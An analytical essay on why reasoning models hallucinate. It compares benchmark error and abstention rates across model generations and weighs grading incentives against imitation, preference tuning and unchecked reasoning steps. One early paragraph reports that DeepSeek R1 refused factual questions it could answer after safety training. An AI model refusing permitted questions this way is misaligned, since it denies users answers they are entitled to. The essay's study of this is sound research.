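The Vectara and PersonQA results measure different failures, though they often appear side by side as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. Vectara's summarisation test gives the model all the facts it needs. The model fails by adding something to them, and could avoid this by leaving the addition out. Saying "I don't know" wouldn't help, because the task doesn't require any fact the model lacks.

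PersonQA gives the model no document, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The model fails by naming a wrong employer or date, and it could avoid this by abstaining. The grading-incentive account is about this choice between guessing and abstaining, so it applies much more directly to PersonQA than to summaries.

The same habit can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on the other. R1 lost marks for correctly adding that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, but it would have earned a point for that fact if a question had asked which country the show comes from.

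DeepSeek's report on R1 describes the opposite failure. R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, mainly because it refused some questions after safety training. DeepSeek stated that R1 could have reached more than 70% accuracy without that training. These refusals don't count as abstention in the sense used here, since they weren't caused by uncertainty about the answer. They do show that later training can make a reasoning model refuse questions it could answer correctly, even after training on right/wrong rewards.

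### Obscure facts from GPT-5 to Gemini 4

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that GPT-5 had "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning". Their example was the SimpleQA comparison in which a small GPT-5 model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini. GPT-5 still guessed often on harder questions. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience two months later, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively.

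Because that rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, it helps to convert it into a share of all questions when comparing models over time. The wrong answers, as a share of all questions, equal accuracy minus the net score. In April 2026, for example, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Where a source gives the net score and the hallucination rate h but not the accuracy, the accuracy follows from

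accuracy = (net score + h) / (1 + h)

with all three written as fractions. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, this gives 0.98/1.5, or 65%.

The table applies these conversions to models at high or maximum reasoning effort, where the source specifies a setting. The April rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a secondary source, Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark*. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

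| Model | Tested | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
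| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they gave wrong answers. In April, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about two points in accuracy, but GPT-5.5 gave roughly 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 differed even more from Gemini 4 Carbon, giving wrong answers about eight times as often with almost the same accuracy.

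The last comparison spans two versions of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or mistaken. It reports that most models scored lower on the new version, so the change can't easily explain why the later models in the table have higher net scores.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain it either. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This check would detect training on the published questions, but not training a model to abstain on questions of this kind, which would lower the rate on both sets.

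Google's models changed the most. Results that The Decoder reported in November 2025 imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 85% of those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives lower hallucination as one of two reasons for that model's higher overall ranking in September. Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, partly because it gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to half of the questions.

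Carbon, the next model, recovered some of the lost coverage. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that its accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate at high reasoning was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. The figure of about 4% also quoted for Carbon is for its medium reasoning setting.

OpenAI's rates changed less steadily. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, along with a 4-point rise in accuracy. Guessing less cannot by itself raise accuracy, so Astra must also have stored more facts or retrieved them more reliably.

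### Higher rates with fewer errors

Claude's hallucination rate rose from 36% for Opus 4.7 to 50% for Opus 5.5 and 57% for Fable 5.2. Across the same three models, wrong answers fell from 20% of all questions to 17% and then 12%. As with the invented model B, the hallucination rate rose because the models answered more questions correctly. The questions they still miss are presumably the hardest, and they guess on about half of those.

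Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the same version of the test was 50%. The newer Astra could still give fewer wrong answers overall if its accuracy rose enough, and only Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. If accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 20% of all questions (50% of the 40% not answered correctly) to about 18% (59% of 30%).

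Live in the Future mixed denominators when it divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. With all questions as the denominator for both figures, the ratio is 37/57, or about 0.65. The article also gives Claude Opus 4.7 an accuracy of about 57%, but the model's net score of 26 and hallucination rate of 36% imply an accuracy of 46%.

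Which of the current models is more reliable depends on how much harm an error does. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 answers about 21 more correctly than Carbon and about 7 more incorrectly. If each error loses 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon scores 54. At 3 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, the two are roughly level. At 9 points per error, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.2 about −29. This assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes, although a model told about a 9-point penalty might well abstain more.

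### Newer system cards

Developers' reports are hard to compare over time because the tests change. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases are closer to real use than PersonQA's questions, but users flag conversations in which something seems to have gone wrong, so an error rate on them would probably overstate how often the model errs in ordinary use. That rate also wouldn't be comparable to the 33% that OpenAI reported for o3 on PersonQA.

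Anthropic has used sets of hard factual questions, and on one of them Claude Mythos Preview answered 27% of all questions wrongly. The "wrong" column in the table above also gives a percentage of all questions, but the questions are different. The gap between Mythos Preview's 27% and Fable 5.2's 12% on AA-Omniscience could therefore come from the questions as easily as from the models.

### Several changes at once

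These reports can show whether a model answers wrongly more or less often than an earlier one on the same questions, but not why, because developers usually change several things at once. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have been a larger model, and OpenAI may also have changed its data and rewards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the two cheaper models' gains in factuality, coding and computer use to "similar methods" to Astra's.

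Size probably affects accuracy and guessing differently. When Grok 4 led on accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its reported 3 trillion parameters might be the reason. Anthropic's models led the overall ranking at the time because they guessed less rather than knew more. Jackson and colleagues also placed Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model without reasoning training, among those with low accuracy and low hallucination rates. A model can therefore abstain often without knowing much or being trained to reason.

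A model's hallucination rate can also change without new training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rose from 4% at its medium reasoning setting to 11% at its high setting, though the training was presumably the same for both. Longer reasoning may have turned some abstentions into answers, just as o3 gave more answers than o1.

The fall from roughly 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Argon is far too large to be due to chance. It could have come from a ternary reward, fine-tuning on examples of abstention, or a better internal signal of doubt that the model had learned to act on, and the published rates would look the same in each case.

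### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test that is closer to everyday chatbot use than benchmarks of obscure facts, which leave out most of what people ask. Staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers by hand for accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

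The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. They sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all four.

This second kind of error arises on questions like those in AbstentionBench that lack a necessary detail. A chatbot that doesn't know where a user lives can ask or set out the rule for each nation. The chatbots that did neither gave answers that were true for some users and false for others. A test with one reference answer per question would mark such an answer right or wrong depending on which nation the question writer had in mind.

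Asking the same question daily also shows whether a chatbot's answer changes, which a single run can't. A chatbot that is wrong one day and right the next, with an equally definite answer both times, would pass or fail an ordinary benchmark depending on the date. Changing answers can be a sign of guessing, as they are when researchers sample a model repeatedly, but in a deployed chatbot they can also come from a software update or different search results.

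Asking each chatbot the same questions daily for ten weeks produces around 70 answers per question, enough to measure consistency well. But there are only 22 questions, all chosen for a British audience, so the share of wrong answers wouldn't reliably show how often chatbots mislead people in general. Full Fact plans further reports over the following year. If it reuses some of the questions, those reports could show whether newer chatbots are better at recognising when their information is out of date.

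## How much of the hallucination the incentives explain

One model can give more false answers than another because it answers more questions or because more of its answers are wrong. The grading-incentive account is mainly about how many questions a model answers. The two effects multiply:

share of all questions answered wrongly = share attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

### Splitting the SimpleQA gap

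o4-mini attempted 97.4% of the plain SimpleQA questions and got 78.9% of those wrong. GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% and got 56.5% of those wrong. Multiplying each model's two rates gives the overall error rates that Kalai and colleagues reported, 76.8% and 20.8%, a gap of 56 percentage points.

To divide the gap, imagine changing GPT-5-mini's two rates one at a time until they match o4-mini's. The result depends on which rate changes first:

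| Rate changed first | Points from attempting more | Points from erring more per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per attempt | 48 | 8 |
| Attempts | 34 | 22 |
| Average of the two orders | 41 | 15 |

The rise in errors per attempt adds 8 points if it is counted first, when it applies only to the 36.8% of questions that GPT-5-mini already attempts, and 22 points if it is counted after the rise in attempts, when it applies to 97.4% of questions. Neither order is more correct. About 14 points of the gap arise only when both rates change, and the first order attributes them to the rise in attempts, while the second attributes them to the rise in errors per attempt.

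The attempt rate and the error rate per attempt also aren't independent, because a model that starts answering questions it used to skip is usually taking on harder ones. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its attempts to 98.5% and its errors per attempt from 56.5% to 77.9%. This reproduced nearly the whole gap, so by this measure willingness to answer accounts for almost all of it.

The split is more even for o1 and o3 on PersonQA. If OpenAI's hallucination rates are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% and got 25% of those wrong, while o3 attempted 92% and got 36% of those wrong. Attempting more questions accounts for 7 points of the 17-point rise if we apply o1's error rate to the extra attempts, or 10 points if we apply o3's. The rest could come from o3 attempting harder questions or from it giving worse answers to the questions o1 also attempted. OpenAI didn't report a run in which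 it told o1 to guess, which would help separate these explanations.

This arithmetic doesn't show why a model answers rather than abstains. A right/wrong reward can cause small models to do this. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, models abstained less under such a reward, and abstention mostly returned when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. But OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, and other parts of training could produce the same gap.

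The split also explains a difference between models, but not all of their errors. When told to guess, both models got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, which limit how many questions it can get right. Its willingness to answer determines how many of the rest it answers incorrectly.

### More attempts under the same reward

A model's willingness to answer can change without new training. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought before answering factual questions, and told most of the models to answer only when sure.

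Longer reasoning mostly changed whether two models, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, answered a question. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned more than eight times longer, its error rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini made slightly fewer errors at higher effort, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather than correct answers.

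The reward was the same at every length, so it can't explain these changes by itself. It could still have contributed if training taught a model to end a long search with an answer. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b invented supporting details as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was the wrong year.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through low-effort chains on SimpleQA and 17% of the way through high-effort ones. The high-effort chains were so much longer that the wrong answer probably still appeared after more tokens. But more reasoning followed it, which gave the model more room to justify a guess.

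### Imitating reasoning examples

If models learn to answer everything by imitating examples, abstention should fall during supervised fine-tuning, before any training with rewards. Abstention did fall at this stage in the two distilled models in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the Tulu 3 models abstained much less on questions with missing context after fine-tuning. They suspect that the training examples included few such questions.

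Some of the guessing that models learn by imitation may come from incentives, because right/wrong rewards may have shaped the models that wrote the examples. But scoring benchmarks differently wouldn't remove the guessing from examples that developers had already collected.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, grouped by how developers had trained them:

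| Training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Up in all four, by 0.6 to 4.7 points | Up in all four, by 2.2 to 4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Down in two, up 0.6 points in one | Down in all three, by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Imitation only | 5 | Down in four, up 0.1 points in one | Down in three, up in two |

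Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone and imitation alone both increase hallucination, while using both in sequence reduces it. But they measured only accuracy, so their results don't separate false answers from abstentions or unfinished responses. In one of their examples of hallucination, a model repeated a line about fear until it ran out of space and gave no answer.

Extra guessing can't explain the falls in accuracy, because a model that replaces abstentions with guesses gets at least as many questions right. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's fall from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA must have another cause, such as trouble recalling facts or finishing an answer. A judge checked the wrong SimpleQA responses of DeepMath-Zero, another model trained by reinforcement learning alone. It found repeated flawed reasoning in 17.8% of them and a final answer that contradicted the reasoning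 in 4.6%, so most had neither problem.

The pairs also differ in more than the order of training. One pair is Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so both versions had identical training. Others compare a finished reasoning model with a pretrained model that had no further training. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that data, rewards and optimization change together in such comparisons.

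The ranking doesn't hold for models that take images either. On four perception tests in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than those that had fine-tuning first, and the model they started from did best. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as unresolved.

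Yao and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They report that training by imitation alone or by reinforcement learning alone damaged the information the classifiers use. However, nine of the ten figures in the table for this result are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

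### False steps that the reward never checks

A final-answer reward gives a false step the same credit as a true one if the answer turns out right. If this lets errors build up in the reasoning, models trained with it should do worse even on tests where they have to answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports results on one such test, HaluEval-QA, in which a model picks the factual answer from two candidates. DeepSeek-V3 got 70.6% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 51.8%. Models can't abstain on this test, so the gap can't come from how often they try to answer.

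Li and Ng read 200 of the cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. The most common cause of R1's errors was a false step in its reasoning. The second most common was a final answer that didn't match sound reasoning. In some cases R1 reached the right answer, kept reasoning, and ended with a wrong one. Li and Ng didn't examine cases where R1 was right and V3 was wrong, so we can't tell from this sample how often reasoning corrects errors.

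Some of the scores are also too low to reflect ignorance alone. Picking at random would get 50% right, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a small distilled model 11.6%. Many of their responses may not have followed the required answer format. And o1 outscored GPT-4o on all three of the study's hallucination tests, so not all reasoning models show the pattern.

Li and Ng's training experiment is stronger evidence. They added a score for each sentence of the reasoning: +1 if Wikipedia text supported it, −1 if the text contradicted it and 0 otherwise. They also reversed the training signal for some sentences, so that a false sentence became less likely even in a response with the right answer. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions, its HaluEval-QA score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, well above the score from ordinary GRPO on the same data.

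Checking the reasoning removed errors that a final-answer reward had left in place, but this doesn't establish that the final-answer reward created them. In Li and Ng's theory, it could create them because a model has to keep its responses varied to find correct answers, and that variety produces falsehoods. The entropy measurements described earlier mostly count against this theory, since ordinary right/wrong training tends to make final answers less varied.

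Unchecked steps are still a problem of incentives in a broad sense, because the reward doesn't depend on whether they are correct. But they need a different remedy, since giving credit for "I don't know" wouldn't show a model which of its steps was false.

### Longer answers with more claims

An essay makes many claims, any of which can be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about 60% of answers with ten claims are free of errors, compared with about 36% of answers with twenty. Reasoning models could therefore produce more answers with errors just by writing more, even if they were no more likely to guess on any single claim.

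This can't explain the SimpleQA gap, because each question asks for one short fact. It matters more for long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from Meta, reports that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more than non-reasoning models in such answers. When the researchers rewarded a model using an existing factuality score, it learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers, much as an error penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything.

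Training with a reward that combined factual precision, detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points, averaged over six tests, while raising the level of detail by 23%. Answers can make more claims without a larger share of them being false, so length alone is a weak explanation for a high error rate per claim. But the drop in errors under a different reward does support the broader idea that rewards matter.

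### Preference tuning and near-certain errors

People may prefer replies that sound sure, in which case preference tuning could make a model overconfident before right/wrong training begins. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They used 22,267 factual questions and followed the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through its training:

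| Stage just completed | Near-certain errors | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 62 | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 25% |
| Preference tuning | 621 | 46% |
| RLVR | 852 | 29% |

Preference tuning accounted for the largest share of the increase, but RLVR accounted for more than a quarter. These shares come from a single sequence of training stages, and a different order might change them.

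Kirichenko and colleagues found that the same preference stage made the model abstain more on unanswerable questions. So one training stage can make a model more likely to decline some questions and more confident in its wrong answers to others. The grading-incentive account, which concerns the choice between answering and abstaining, doesn't predict that combination.

None of this evidence tests what human raters like. Some of the added confidence seems to come from the algorithm, which can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected replies. When Huang and colleagues limited this widening in Mistral-7B, the model made up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors than it did with the standard method.

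The chat format also contributes to the overconfidence and, judging by Huang and colleagues' counts, seems to play a larger role than they give it. They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' parameters. The pretrained version of Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors. The finished version made 637 in its usual chat format, but 108 when given the same bare text as the pretrained version. Only 90 of the 619 additional errors therefore remained without the chat format. About a third of the additional errors remained for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B.

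Near-certain errors are also a minority, making up 5% to 16% of the responses marked wrong in the five finished models that Huang and colleagues compared with their pretrained versions. An error penalty with a 95% threshold would give a model no reason to withhold these answers unless training also corrected its confidence. The models were less certain of most of the other errors, so they could have avoided many of them by withholding answers they doubted, but they would also have withheld many correct answers.

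### Mistaking a familiar name for a known fact

Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025 that some hallucinations begin with a faulty internal signal. On this view, a model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name switches that default off. If the model recognises a person but doesn't know the fact in question, it may answer anyway. Errors should then cluster on somewhat familiar names, whereas a general incentive to guess should also produce answers about names the model has never seen.

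Huang and colleagues found that the rate of near-certain errors peaked for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This fits the idea loosely, since the peak wasn't among the most obscure subjects. But page views are a crude measure of what a model recognises, and the researchers didn't look for the signal itself. When they sampled the near-certain errors ten more times, 68.4% came back as the same false answer. Those errors look more like false memories than guesses that vary between attempts.

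Results on unanswerable maths problems, by contrast, fit a habit of continuing to reason better than a failure to detect that the problem can't be answered. Liu and colleagues took cases where models had reasoned until they ran out of tokens, and asked for an answer at various points along the way. In more than half of these cases, the model could correctly abstain at one of those points, so it had the information it needed to stop but kept going. However, a maths problem with a missing number doesn't depend on recognising a name, so this result can't rule out the known-entity explanation for factual questions.

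### The 2026 models as a test

Error rates fell before accuracy-only benchmarks changed, which suggests that those benchmarks were not what kept models guessing. Google's models are the clearest case. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gave roughly 38 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier, and only about 5 fewer right ones, though the questions had changed somewhat. The newer model mostly declined to answer questions it would have gotten wrong.

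Most major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar says this of MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, but these are older tests that no longer separate the best models. The Artificial Analysis index is better evidence, since most of its total score still rewards attempts. Google evidently reduced errors without a general reform of benchmarks, which counts against the strongest version of the claim about evaluation.

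A weaker version of the incentive explanation could still be right, because evaluation did partly change. The index added AA-Omniscience between the two Gemini results. Google may have trained Gemini to abstain in response to the new measure, or for the sake of its users. But OpenAI faced the same public index, and GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was still about five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, so developers' own priorities and methods must matter as well as the scoring. Without records of how each company trained and selected its models, we can't tell from the timing how much each influence mattered.

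### An experiment that could divide the causes

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would require training the models under strict control of the data, the number of updates and the settings. Researchers could start with one open pretrained model and vary four parts of its later training:

| Part of training | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples | All end in an answer | Some end in a justified abstention |
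| Preference tuning | Standard | Capped, as in Huang and colleagues' method |
| Reward for "I don't know" | Same as for a wrong answer | Higher than for a wrong answer |
| Steps in the reasoning | Unchecked | Checked against evidence |

Running each of the 16 combinations three times would show how much results vary by chance. Some training problems would have to be unanswerable, and the model would need to abstain sometimes at the start, or the higher reward for abstaining would have nothing to reinforce. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours to train a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. At that rate, the reinforcement learning for 48 runs would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, though longer chains and checking each step would add to that total.

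Each trained model would answer the same factual questions twice, once with no mention of abstaining and once with an instruction to guess. Researchers would use the forced guesses to check whether training had changed what the model could recall, and the other condition to measure how willing it was to answer. They would also ask for long answers and measure the number of claims separately from the share that are false. To test the known-entity explanation, they could strengthen or weaken the internal signal in each model and record whether abstention changed.

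Researchers could then average the effect of each training choice over every combination of the others, as the SimpleQA table averages the two orders. If changing the reward for abstaining removed most of the false answers regardless of the model's reasoning examples and preference method, the grading-incentive account would explain most of the hallucination in that model. If the change worked only when the reasoning examples also included abstentions, the effect would depend on both reward and imitation, and no single percentage would describe the reward's part.
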